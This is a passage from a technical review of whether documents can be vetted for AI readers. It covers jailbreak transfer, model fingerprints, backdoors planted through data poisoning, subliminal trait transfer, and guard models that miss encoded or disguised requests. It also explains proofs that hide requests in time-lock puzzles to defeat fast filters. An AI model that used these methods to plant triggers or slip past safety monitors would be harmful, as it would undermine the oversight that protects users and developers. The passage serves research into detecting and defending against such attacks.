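Gubri and colleagues give several reasons why their suffixes don't transfer. Making a model output a specific number is harder than making it generally willing to help. Their search ran for 1,500 steps on a single model, three times as many as in the original jailbreak method, so the suffixes overfitted to that model. They also banned digits and number-related words from the suffixes. Without this ban, the false positive rate for suffixes optimised on Llama rose from 0.13 to 3.82 percent, because the suffixes could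 contain hints about the number that also worked on other models.

Attackers can also choose which models a suffix affects. Suffixes that the researchers optimised on Vicuna-7B and Guanaco-7B together worked on both more than 80 percent of the time. However, the effect of the Llama suffixes depended partly on the system prompt, and some system prompts made them unreliable.

Later work suggests that a reaction specific to one model can survive modifications to it. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, built about 300 prompts per model, each of which makes the model slightly prefer one word over another as the start of its answer. They looked for the same pattern of preferences in 463 models that others had made by further training and 230 that others had made by compression. Using only the models' text output, they recognised between 81 and 98 percent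 of the models derived from a given original, with false positive rates of at most 1.5 percent. The method still worked when both words were single tokens in the two tokenizers they compared, so differences in how tokenizers split words can't be the main explanation.

Hu and colleagues also tested TRAP, with Llama-3-8B as the original model, and got much worse results. It recognised 59.6 percent of the further-trained descendants and wrongly flagged 50.0 percent of unrelated models. They say that exact answers are fragile when someone modifies a model, which can explain the misses but not the false alarms, since an unrelated model should almost never produce the right number. The two groups may have counted matches differently.

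These fingerprints cause harmless outputs, and making an agent take a harmful action may be harder. Still, they show that a text can reliably affect one model without affecting closely related models.

### Is there a worst-case test model?

A worst-case test model would react to every text that is active on any model in the class a tester cares about. If it did not react to a text, that text would be safe for the whole class.

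Suppose that each attack had a strength, each model had a resistance, and an attack worked whenever its strength exceeded the model's resistance. Any attack that worked on one model would then also work on the least resistant model. Testers would want to use this weakest model, while attackers would want to develop their attacks on the strongest. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* examines a related idea, whether jailbreaks transfer from large models to small ones reliably enough for the small ones to serve as a defence.

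In that 2026 paper's example, a jailbreak drew unsafe answers from both a Llama model with 70 billion parameters and a model with 125 million.

The data fit this picture only roughly. DeepSeek-R1, the most vulnerable web agent, resisted 11 to 24 percent of the attacks that worked on each of the other models. In the Arena replay, Qwen3 VL was the most susceptible target, but only 53 percent of the 2,679 attacks worked on it, even though they included the ones that had originally succeeded against it. Some of these failures are due to chance, since each attack ran only once.

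An attack that the model must decode can fail on a weaker model and work on a stronger one. *The Trojan Example* (2025) studied jailbreaks that disguise a harmful request, for instance by encoding it. Prompts optimised on GPT-4o worked on Llama3-8B only about 17 percent of the time. Llama3-8B seemed to try to comply but could not decode the request, so its answers were incoherent. Prompts optimised on Llama3-8B used simpler disguises, and 93 percent of them worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash. A tester who relied on Llama3-8B because it is a weak model would have judged most of the prompts that worked on GPT-4o safe.

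So a text needs at least two numbers, the ability it demands and its strength, and so does a model:

Active if ability ≥ demand and strength > resistance

If an attack's success depends mainly on whether the model obeys it, the attack tends to carry over to less resistant models. If the model must first decode the attack, it works only on more capable models. An ordinary proxy, tested in place of the model that will read the text, can't catch both kinds, because a small, obedient model misses the encoded attacks, while a model like Opus 4.5 can decode more of them but resists most of the plain ones.

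A developer could try to build a proxy that covers both by training the most capable model available to obey every instruction. It would probably catch more attacks than any ordinary model. But it would also obey legitimate instructions, such as an approved request for payment, so someone would have to check many false alarms. The proxy would also no longer be the most capable model once a better one came out.

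Two numbers, one for capability and one for obedience, are also not enough to predict which attacks will work on a model. Models differ in which encodings they can read, as the experiments with invisible characters showed, and GLM-4.5 obeyed forged markers in its own format but ignored those in other models' formats. A proxy with the wrong tokenizer or chat template would miss such attacks, however capable and obedient it was.

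A varied panel of models covers more than any single proxy. It should include a model that resists very little, a highly capable one, and members of several families with their own templates. In the web-agent benchmark, 9 of the 80 attacks that worked on GPT-5 failed on DeepSeek-R1 and 8 failed on Claude Sonnet 3.7, so at most 8, and possibly none, failed on both. Adding a model helps most when it is vulnerable to attacks that fail on the others. But a string tuned to a single model, like the fingerprints, will probably get past any panel that leaves that model out. Some fingerprints also depend on the system prompt, so the panel should include the model that will read the text, with its real settings.

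## Text whose effect was trained into the model

Researchers found the fingerprint strings by searching for reactions that a model already had. Training can also make a model react to a text that would otherwise have no effect. Security researchers call such a text a trigger and the hidden behaviour a backdoor. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) compares a backdoor to a learned conditional instruction to do what the attacker chose if the trigger appears. A backdoored model is a real example of the kind of reader invented for the proof that no text is safe for every possible reader.

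The best-known examples come from *Sleeper Agents* (2024) by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) recounts how the team trained models that behaved helpfully during evaluation and switched to harmful behaviour on a cue such as the year in the system prompt. Microsoft adds that a range of safety training methods failed to remove the backdoors. Years often appear in ordinary text, so an inspector would have no reason to object to one.

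### How few documents it takes

Hubinger and colleagues controlled their models' training. An outsider without that control can try data poisoning, which means publishing text that a developer may later collect as training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how much text this takes. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. A model that learned the pattern would write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

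The study scored the gibberish by its perplexity, which is higher the less predictable a text is. A rise of 50 is noticeable. With 250 documents the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents did not produce a working backdoor. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016 percent of the largest model's, so success depended on the number of documents rather than their share of the text. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training text, which would be an unrealistic amount for a large model.

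The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further on a smaller dataset. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to answer harmful requests only when the trigger followed them. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the backdoor.

Anthropic, which took part in the study, cautions that the result may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour. It also notes that earlier researchers found it harder to plant backdoors that affect code or bypass safety training. Further training on clean text slowly weakened a similar backdoor that made a model switch languages. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. A simple backdoor takes little effort to plant, but the study is not evidence that any commercial assistant has one.

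An inspector is more likely to detect the poisoned documents than the trigger. The poisoned documents in this study contained hundreds of tokens of gibberish, which a filter on the training data could catch. A web page that contains only the trigger lacks that gibberish. The page could even pass a check before any poisoned documents are published, then affect the next model if a developer trains that model on those documents.

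In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), the trigger is the length of the input rather than a phrase. A model with this backdoor reveals its system prompt when the input is long enough. *SilentCall* (2026) describes agents that make a hidden tool call in response to an ordinary cue in the system's context. The user gets the same answer whether or not the cue is present. Cleaning the input can't remove such a cue unless the defender already knows what it is.

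### What fine-tuned models inherit

Many developers take someone else's model and train it for their own task, which weakens some backdoors but doesn't reliably remove them. *MetaBackdoor* fine-tuned a backdoored model to classify news articles, and the backdoor still worked about 40 percent of the time. The model classified 91.55 percent of articles correctly, compared with 91.68 percent for a clean one, so an ordinary performance test would not have revealed the backdoor. *Backdoor4Good* (2026), which plants conditional behaviours for useful purposes, found that they often survived fine-tuning on similar data but could weaken when the new data was very different.

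Distilling a teacher model into a student can also change when a trigger works. In *Inherited or Learned?*, Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) used a rare string that made the teacher refuse, and varied only its position in the training prompts. When the string appeared at random positions, the backdoor became less selective for the exact string in all nine teacher-student pairs. When it always came at the end of the instruction, Llama and Gemma students learned the backdoor from 150 poisoned examples even without a teacher. Gemma teachers reacted to the string anywhere in a prompt, but their students reacted only when it came at the end, so a test that placed it in the middle would have missed the student's backdoor.

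Developers might be able to remove backdoors that nobody has found. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) studied a model whose developers had planted two language-switching backdoors, one for French and one for German, during its original training. Training the model to ignore one backdoor's trigger also removed the other backdoor. However, the two backdoors caused very similar behaviour, and an unknown backdoor may have little in common with a known one.

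### Finding a backdoor with access to the model

The model's own files contain evidence that the trigger text lacks. Microsoft reports three signs of a backdoor:

- The model processes the trigger almost independently of the rest of the prompt, and its output becomes much less random.
- It has memorised parts of the poisoned training data and can reproduce them, sometimes including the trigger.
- Part of the trigger is often enough to set off the behaviour, and in some models a single token is.

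Microsoft's scanner extracts memorised text from a model and ranks pieces of it as possible triggers. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, a true false alarm rate of 20 percent would still be consistent with that result at 95 percent confidence. The scanner works less well when the backdoor produces varied output, such as insecure code. It also needs the model's weights, so customers who access a commercial model over the internet can't use it.

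The third sign doesn't mean that everything that resembles a trigger will work. Similar-looking strings mostly failed to set off the language-switching backdoor in Souly and colleagues' study. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) presents a method that found phrases close in meaning to the triggers of two backdoored models, but none of them set off either backdoor. Microsoft's results may differ because it tested fragments of the real trigger. A tester who guesses roughly the right topic can still see nothing unusual in the model's answers.

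A developer can also watch the model's internal state as it reads. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), features of that state separated prompts containing a trigger from other prompts almost perfectly, but the researchers knew the triggers and used them to find the features. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites probes that detected, with an AUROC above 0.99, when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave, in some cases without any examples of the trigger. Such a probe could protect a running system from a document that no inspector would flag. But the result comes from models that researchers had backdoored themselves, and using the probe requires access to the model as it reads.

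### Numbers that carry a preference

A text can also change a model that trains on it, even if the text contains no trigger and no visible poison. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. In their best-known experiment, a system prompt tells a teacher model that it loves an animal, such as owls, and the teacher then continues lists of random numbers. The researchers discard any answer that isn't just correctly formatted numbers. They then train a student, a fresh copy of the same model without the system prompt, on the remaining lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names owls more often than it did before training.

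Training on any list of numbers might change a model's answers, so the experiment needs a control. A second student trains on numbers from a teacher that had no such system prompt, and the effect is the difference between the two students' answers. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) repeated the experiment with 10,000 lists per teacher and tested preferences for politicians as well as animals. On Qwen2.5-7B, the control student named Donald Trump in about 0.06 percent of answers, compared with about 78 percent for the student whose teacher was prompted to love Trump. But Qwen students whose teachers were prompted to love elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control did.

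A simple classifier could hardly tell the teacher's lists of numbers from the control lists (AUROC 0.53). *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) notes that Cloud and colleagues also asked other models to judge the data and put it in a model's prompt as examples, but neither method identified the trait. So the same numbers can change a model that trains on them without affecting one that only reads them.

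### Why the base model matters

Cloud and colleagues found the effect when teacher and student came from the same base model. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, report that it dropped to almost nothing when Qwen trained on data from GPT-4o. A short calculation shows why a shared starting point helps. Suppose that the teacher's weights differ from the shared starting weights by a small change d. Its output on some input then shifts by about Jd, where J is the table of derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. If the student starts from the same weights and takes a small step to reduce its squared difference from the teacher's output, that step is proportional to JᵀJd. Its overlap with the teacher's change is

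d · JᵀJd = |Jd|² ≥ 0

so the step never points away from the teacher, whatever the input is about. A student with different starting weights has a different J, and the guarantee disappears. The calculation applies to a teacher whose weights someone has changed, whereas most experiments change only the teacher's system prompt.

Hadley and Gultepe tested a related idea, that the link between an animal and certain numbers comes from accidents of the weights and not from meaning, such as the saying that cats have nine lives. They added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy copy as both teacher and student. The effect grew by a factor of 1.9 in Gemma and 1.3 in Llama, whereas noise should have weakened it if the link depended on meaning. This supports the idea that a student needs the same accidental links as its teacher, though they don't claim that noise explains the whole effect.

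### Is it an artifact?

In 2026, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, challenged the importance of the effect. LoRA is a cheap method of fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning can change every weight in a table W₀, but LoRA leaves W₀ alone and adds the product of two much smaller tables:

W = W₀ + (α ÷ r) × BA

Here B and A are the small tables, α sets the size of the change, and the rank r limits its complexity. On Qwen2.5-7B, a preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and a preference for eagles at rank 64. Transfer weakened at higher ranks and disappeared with full fine-tuning.

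The effect also depended on the system prompt. After training on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, a Qwen student named wolves in 50.4 percent of answers when the test used the same system prompt as the training. Without a system prompt, the rate was 12.9 percent, not far above the original model's 8.9 percent. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is too fragile to pass on behaviour reliably. This fragility also makes a dataset harder to check, because a student can seem unaffected in the test but show the trait under the product's system prompt.

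van der Weijden and colleagues found another limit. Ministral-8B, a French model, showed essentially no effect for any type of trait, with either number lists or chess moves. They suggest that the vulnerability may be avoidable. However, they trained all their students with LoRA at rank 8, where Nief and colleagues had found only a weak effect for eagles even on Qwen. Results for Llama 3.1 give another reason for caution. Nief and colleagues found no subliminal learning in it, while Hadley and Gultepe, who searched for suitable training settings for each model, got it to name the target animal almost 100 percent of the time. Ministral's result may therefore reflect the training method as much as the model.

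In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) contradict the strongest form of both the LoRA explanation and the shared-model condition. They produced the effect with full fine-tuning in Pythia-160M, a small open model, so LoRA is not necessary. They also trained students on number lists from teachers with different starting weights, training data or architecture. The table shows the share of students that were more likely to name the target animal than every control student, and the median increase in probability among those students.

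| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different starting weights and training text | 37% | 2.5 |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

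The effect is unlikely to be due to chance. Between Pythia and OLMo, for example, 774 students beat every control, while randomly shuffling the results produced more than 229 such students only 5% of the time. But the effect is much smaller between different models, and the medians leave out all the students that failed to beat the controls. The models were also small and not instruction-tuned, and the strongest transfer between Pythia models often required so much training that it damaged their general language ability.

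The three results are compatible if a shared base model makes transfer much stronger but isn't strictly necessary, and if the training method determines whether the effect is large enough to see. The original experiment's result then still holds, but a developer can't assume that a dataset is harmless just because a different model wrote it.

### Approving a dataset once

The reader of a dataset is a starting model and a training method. An approval based on one student model covers only that combination, and a later developer may change both.

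Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, show that a dataset can contain a trait that a particular student fails to learn. Their method, SALVE, searches for the system prompt that best explains the data. For numbers y that a teacher wrote in response to requests x, it looks for the prompt s that minimises

Loss(s) = average of −log p(y | x, s)

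where p is the probability that the model gives to those numbers under that prompt. With enough data, the teacher's real prompt has the lowest loss. Searching through all possible sentences is impractical, so SALVE first finds a list of vectors that works as a prompt, then has the model put it into words and keeps the wording that fits the data best. In 18 of 20 runs, the recovered prompt named the right animal. Seven methods that searched for the prompt without first turning such vectors into words never named it.

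SALVE also recovered the trait from datasets that had no measurable effect on the corresponding student. When the researchers changed the training, either by adding tokens to the student's system prompt or by training only its table of token vectors, some models that had shown no sign of the trait acquired it. Training one student and finding nothing is therefore weak evidence that a dataset is safe to use in future. SALVE is a better check, but it needs access to a model's internals. In the number experiments, it used the same model that had produced the data. It also worked across models on real preference data that the researchers had selected to carry a trait, so it does not always need the same model as the teacher.

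A check also has to test for the right trait. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, measured how training on one teacher's data changed the probability of 30 possible answers. In 678 of 900 cases, some other answer gained more than the teacher's preferred answer. For example, a teacher told to prefer emerald could raise the student's probability of saying "green" more than that of saying "emerald". They tested only students that shared a base model with the teacher. *Measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices* notes that there is still no reliable way to predict which traits a training run will pass on.

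Draganov and colleagues found that training on ordinary-looking text, which is more common training data than number lists, can transfer a sentiment from one model family to another even after strict filtering. They recommend examining the trained model as well as the data.

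## How far a scanner can stand in for the reader

A developer who can't test every document on the model that will read it can use a scanner that costs less to run. According to *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026), most production systems use guard models, which are separate, usually smaller models that label a text safe or unsafe before the main model (the target) handles it. Some guards also check the target's answer.

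A guard is a reader with its own tokenizer, chat template, training and ability to decode. Its verdict on a text x therefore depends on the guard rather than on R, the reader in Safe(x, R). If a text is active for one target and inert for another, a guard that reads only the text gives the same verdict for both, so it is wrong about one of them.

A detector can avoid depending on the model that reads a text by checking only whether the text contains an injection, which is easier than determining whether the injection would work. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) scores detectors separately on attacks that changed the target model's behaviour and attacks that failed, including those where the target only quoted or refused the injected instruction. Detecting the presence of an injection is enough for someone who wants to remove every injection, but it doesn't show which documents would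 have affected a particular target.

### One guard, two targets

Most measurements of guards use harmful requests from users rather than instructions planted in documents. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, September 2026) compared what guards catch with what the target model would have answered. Karne prepared 647 harmful requests, each with an indirect, a direct and a blunt wording. A target counted as answering a request if it complied in at least one of eight tries. Karne set each guard's threshold so that it flagged 1 percent of 10,000 ordinary chat prompts.

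Gemma-4-31B answered 340 of the indirect requests, 71 of the direct ones and 12 of the blunt ones. The guards flagged the indirect requests least often and the blunt ones most often. Llama Guard 3, for example, flagged 15 percent of the indirect requests and 94 percent of the blunt ones.

Karne then replaced the target with Qwen3-32B. The guards read only the requests, so their scores stayed the same, but the new target answered more requests. The last four rows of the table count the requests that the target refused in the blunt wording but answered in a softer one, and that the guard let through.

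| | Gemma-4-31B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect requests answered (of 647) | 340 | 482 |
| Refused when blunt, answered when softer | 344 | 470 |
| Missed by gpt-oss-safeguard | 153 | 195 |
| Missed by WildGuard | 177 | 229 |
| Missed by Qwen3Guard | 245 | 293 |
| Missed by Llama Guard 3 | 321 | 422 |

Each guard let through 20 to 31 percent more of these requests when the target was Qwen3-32B instead of Gemma. The share it missed fell slightly, from 44 to 41 percent for gpt-oss-safeguard. A developer could therefore have used the Gemma results to estimate the miss rate on Qwen3-32B fairly well, but not the number of harmful answers.

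Two automated graders judged the answers to the indirect requests against the original request, and for 297 of Gemma's 344 requests both rated at least one answer harmful. This suggests that the indirect requests were not just milder ones that the target was right to answer.

The guards were also worst at catching the requests that the target answered. Llama Guard 3 caught 26 percent of the indirect requests that Gemma refused and 4 percent of those it answered. Karne attributes this to guards and targets both treating blunt wording as a sign of harm. To test this, Karne shifted Qwen3Guard's internal state by the average difference between its states for blunt and indirect requests. With the text unchanged, the guard flagged all the indirect requests that Gemma had answered, up from 26 percent. A shift derived only from harmless requests raised the figure to 96 percent, while a random shift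 of the same size had no effect.

Even probes that read the internal state of Gemma, the target model, missed most of the indirect requests it answered. The two probes caught only 21 and 22 percent of these, compared with 67 and 71 percent of those it refused. All seven monitors combined, held to the same overall false-alarm rate, missed 184 of the 344 requests, more than the best guard missed alone.

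Training Qwen3Guard on all three wordings worked better. It caught 98 percent of new indirect requests that Gemma answered, up from 24 percent, but it also flagged 16 percent of harmless requests in indirect wording. When the training included harmless requests in all three wordings, the catch rate was 89 percent and the false alarm rate on indirect text fell to 1.1 percent. However, the retrained guard flagged 9 percent of harmless prompts that contained a violent word, such as a question about how to kill a computer process, up from 0.4 percent before retraining.

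### A proof that fast filters can fail

The guards in Karne's experiment failed because they were too similar to the target, but a guard can also fail because it is much weaker than the target. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that for some models, a filter cannot work if it runs much faster than the model does.

The proof starts with an innocent generator G, a simple program that can write many different harmless prompts at random. The filter has to accept nearly all of these prompts, since otherwise it could succeed by blocking everything. Ball and colleagues then construct an adversarial generator G′, whose prompts each hide a harmful request, and a model M′ that can find and carry out the hidden request.

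To hide the request, G′ uses a time-lock puzzle, a locked message that anyone can open, but only after t steps of computation. Using more computers does not help, because each step needs the result of the previous one. In the version that Ball and colleagues use, each step squares a number r and keeps the remainder after division by a large number n. After t steps, this gives the key:

Key = r^(2ᵗ) mod n

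The sender can lock the message quickly because they made n by multiplying two primes, p and q. They divide 2ᵗ by (p − 1)(q − 1) and use the remainder as a much smaller exponent. For example, if n = 7 × 11 = 77, r = 2 and t = 10, someone who doesn't know the primes squares ten times and gets 16. The sender divides 2¹⁰ = 1,024 by 6 × 10 = 60, gets a remainder of 4, and computes 2⁴ = 16. When n is hundreds of digits long, finding the primes is impractical, so a solver has to do all the squarings.

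A long random-looking number in a prompt would be suspicious, so G′ hides the puzzle in its choice of words. Like other language models, G uses random bits to choose among possible next words. If four words are equally likely, two bits decide which one it writes. G′ chooses words in the same way but takes the bits from the puzzle and the encrypted request. These bits look random to anyone who hasn't had time to solve the puzzle, so the resulting prompt looks like one of G's. M′ recovers the bits from the words, solves the puzzle and carries out the request. If it finds no puzzle, it answers the prompt normally.

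Theorem 1 assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, meaning that nobody can find a way around the t steps. It then states that for every such G, there are a G′ and an M′ for which no filter F that runs much faster than M′ can tell the two kinds of prompt apart. In other words,

Pr(F blocks a prompt from G′) ≈ Pr(F blocks a prompt from G)

A filter that blocks 1 percent of innocent prompts therefore blocks only about 1 percent of adversarial ones.

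A slower filter could solve the puzzle, but Theorems 2 and 3 also cover slower filters, even ones more powerful than the model, as long as they can't break standard cryptography. In Theorem 2, the attacker and the model share a secret key. In Theorem 3, the model has a public key available to everyone, including the filter, and a matching secret key that only the model has. Both theorems assume a model that cooperates with the attacker, much like one with a planted backdoor.

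### What the theorem leaves open

The earlier argument that no text is safe for every reader also used a specially built model, but anyone who knew that model's trigger could check a text for it instantly. Theorem 1 is stronger because it shows that a quick check can fail even when everyone knows exactly how the reader, M′, works.

The theorem does not show that any existing model behaves like M′. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that they built M′ for the proof and that its behaviour may be contrived. In a later version of the paper, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), Ball, Gluch and colleagues reply that an external filter should work for every model, whatever its internals, so a single counterexample is enough. This is a good reply to the promise of a universal filter, but the counterexample is little evidence of how often a filter will fail in a particular product.

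Ordinary documents may also be easy to filter. The theorem proves only that some adversarial prompts look innocent. The injections that Khodayari and colleagues found on real websites mostly came from a few crude templates, which a guard could learn to recognise. The puzzle's numbers are also typically thousands of bits long, so it would not fit in a short email or a form with a few permitted entries.

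Ball and colleagues draw the broader conclusion that filters without access to a model's internals cannot make it safe. Theorem 1 alone does not support this, because the filter in its proof fails for lack of time. Reading the code of M′ would not let the filter skip the t steps needed to open the puzzle, and with as much time as M′, it could open the puzzle itself. A separate theorem, on filters that check a model's output, covers filters that run longer than the model, but in that proof Ball and colleagues construct the measure of harm as well as the model.

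Some defences rewrite suspicious prompts instead of rejecting them. *The Defense Trilemma* (2026) proves that such a defence can't make every output safe if it gives similar prompts similar rewrites and leaves safe prompts unchanged. The proof doesn't cover defences that can reject prompts.

### The older argument from undecidability

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) used Rice's theorem in *LLM Censorship* to argue that perfect filtering is impossible. Under this theorem, no algorithm can determine for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have it or none do. A prompt can contain a program for the model to run, so no filter can always determine whether a prompt describes forbidden behaviour.

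Rice's theorem applies to idealised computers with unlimited memory. Glukhov and colleagues point out that real prompts and computers are finite, so the theorem does not strictly apply to them. A filter could then, in principle, run the program and see what happens. The remaining obstacle is the time this takes. Ball and colleagues' theorem addresses that obstacle, so it is more relevant to real filters, although it depends on an unproven cryptographic assumption that Rice's theorem does not need.

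Glukhov and colleagues also prove a result about outputs of limited length. If a filter permits some outputs and forbids others, a user and a model could agree on a code that replaces a forbidden text with a permitted one. The user can decode the permitted text, so it is now as harmful as the forbidden one. A filter without information about which codes the user knows therefore has to permit everything or nothing. This resembles the shopping list that triggers a specially built reader, because most of the information is in the code, not the text. Glukhov and colleagues do not prove a matching result for inputs.

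### Guards on encoded text

Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) reports that researchers have demonstrated the gap between guards and their targets on deployed commercial systems. Tests on encoded text give some idea of its size. Ball and colleagues found that Llama Guard 2 let through 34 percent of 1,097 known jailbreaks in plain text and between 66 and 88 percent of them in five encodings. ShieldGemma, a smaller guard from Google, let through 79 percent in plain text and 78 to 92 percent when encoded. These rates don't measure whether a target could have decoded the encoded jailbreaks that the guards missed.

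*TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 guards on prompts in English and Chinese, and on the reasoning and answers that four small models produced in response. It scored them by F1, which combines the share of unsafe texts that a guard catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. On the prompts, scores ranged from 40 percent for the first Llama Guard to 91 percent for PolyGuard-8B, so guards differ as much as other readers do.

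Of the ten attack strategies in the benchmark, encoding the prompt lowered the scores most. The table shows F1 scores, in percent, for two of the best guards when they judged the reasoning and answers.

| Guard | Reasoning, all prompts | Reasoning, encoded prompts | Answers, all prompts | Answers, encoded prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 84.3 | 38.9 | 86.1 | 35.2 |
| PolyGuard-8B | 82.6 | 15.3 | 84.2 | 29.9 |

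Part of the drop may have occurred because the four models produced few harmful answers, since they were small and may often have failed to decode the prompts. F1 tends to fall when unsafe cases are rare, even if a guard's error rates stay the same.

A guard model that passes a harmful encoded text may have failed to decode it, or may have decoded it and still labelled it safe. More training on verdicts can fix the second failure but not the first. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Unread or Unenforced?*, tried to distinguish these failures in Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard. They trained a probe on each guard's internal state to separate harmful from harmless requests in plain text, then applied it to the same requests in 19 encodings. If the probe still worked, the guard's internal state contained the harmful meaning.

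An ordinary significance test suggested that Llama Guard could read 17 of the encodings and WildGuard 12. But the harmful and harmless requests differed in length, even after encoding, so the probe could partly rely on length. It could also recognise requests from its training data. After controls for these and other problems, only three encodings remained for Llama Guard and four for WildGuard. Llama Guard had seemed to read 77 of 100 requests in a simple letter cipher without blocking any. This was the largest effect in the first analysis, but it disappeared, and the model Llama Guard was built from could not decode that cipher at all.

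The clearest remaining result is for text interleaved with invisible zero-width characters. Of 100 harmful requests in this form, Llama Guard read but failed to block about 8, and WildGuard about 7. Neither guard blocked more than 2 of 100 requests in any true cipher. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the guards could read the enciphered requests, because a simple probe may miss meaning that a guard represents in a more complicated way. Even when the probe finds the meaning, it can't show that the guard used it to reach its verdict.

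The two guards, Llama Guard and WildGuard, differed sharply on an encoding that replaces ordinary letters with the wider versions used in East Asian typography. Llama Guard blocked 85 of 100 harmful requests, and WildGuard blocked none. Anyone who relies on a guard's result therefore has to specify the guard as well as the target model.

### Letting the target decode first

If a guard can't read a text that the target can, the target could translate it for the guard. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested this in *Blind, Not Weak* (2026) with targets that accept both images and text. The target first copies out any text in an image and describes the rest, then restates the request in plain language without answering it. The guard judges the restatement, and if the guard approves, the target answers the original input.

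The test covered five guards and eleven ways of disguising a harmful request, five in text and six in images. Four of the guards read only text, so they could not detect a request inside an image. The table shows how many percentage points the block rate rose when the guards received the image text as transcribed by the target model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

| Guard | Harmful requests in images | Harmless requests in images |
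|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | +84 | +69 |
| Qwen3Guard | +80 | +70 |
| Llama Guard 3 | +70 | +9 |
| ThinkGuard | +69 | +26 |
| GuardReasoner-VL, which can read images | +17 | +28 |

The same transcription caused nearly eight times as many false alarms in WildGuard as in Llama Guard. The harmless requests came from a benchmark whose prompts are designed to look harmful, so transcription would probably cause fewer false alarms on ordinary traffic.

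Restating a request can remove the evidence a guard needs to block it. WildGuard blocked 92 percent of the harmful image requests when it read the raw transcription, but about 69 percent when it read the restatement. The guards blocked 97.4 percent of requests in plain text, 43.4 percent of the same requests written as computer code, and only 18 to 27 percent after the target had restated the code in plain language.

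The benefit is also smaller against an attacker who can try several disguises. Zhang and colleagues counted an attack as successful if any of the eleven disguises of a request produced a harmful answer. Attacks on Qwen2.5-VL-7B succeeded for 89 percent of requests with no defence, 66 percent with the best guard alone, and 68 percent with the best combination of guard and decoding. For InternVL3-8B, the figures were 94, 82 and 70 percent respectively. Decoding therefore seemed to help InternVL3-8B but not Qwen2.5-VL-7B, although none of its effects on this measure remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

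When the guard judged both the transcription and the restatement, and blocked the request if either looked unsafe, the attacker's success rate fell to between 43 and 69 percent. But with most guards, the system then refused 83 to 91 percent of the harmless requests. Even without a guard, Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused 26 percent of them and InternVL3-8B refused 60 percent. No combination in the main experiment kept the attacker's success rate at or below 40 percent while refusing less than 70 percent of harmless requests.

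This defence lets the check use the target's own decoding ability, so Theorem 1 does not rule it out, but the verdict applies only to that target. A new target may decode more of the text or restate it differently. The two targets in this experiment differed in how they restated text, with InternVL3-8B tending to copy the words from an image even when asked to rephrase them. A developer who changes the target therefore has to redo the transcription and have the guard judge the new version. The target must also report faithfully what it decodes, and an injection could interfere with that report because the target has to read the text to decode it.

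### Small models as test readers

Another option is to have a smaller model answer the prompt and check its answers. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* tests this with models of 125 and 135 million parameters. The small model writes 20 draft answers to each prompt, and Llama Guard 2 judges the prompt together with each draft. The system blocks the prompt if more than 15 percent of the drafts look unsafe. The threshold can be this low because ordinary prompts almost never produce an unsafe draft, so the system can catch a jailbreak even if it fails on most of the drafts.

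The version with the 125-million-parameter model missed an average of 32 percent fewer jailbreaks than Llama Guard 2 did when given only the prompt. The reduction was 57 percent for suffixes found with an automatic search called GCG, but only 8 percent for AutoDAN, which evolves readable prompts. Both systems accepted 98 percent of harmless prompts.

The difference between the attacks fits how well they carried over to small models. GCG prompts optimised on large models worked on some small models up to 88 percent of the time. AutoDAN's highest rate was 53 percent, and most of its rates were below 20 percent. The rate also depended on which large model the attacker used. Prompts about violence that worked on Llama-3-70B carried over to two of the small models 70 to 90 percent of the time, while similar prompts built on Qwen1.5-72B often did so less than 20 percent of the time.

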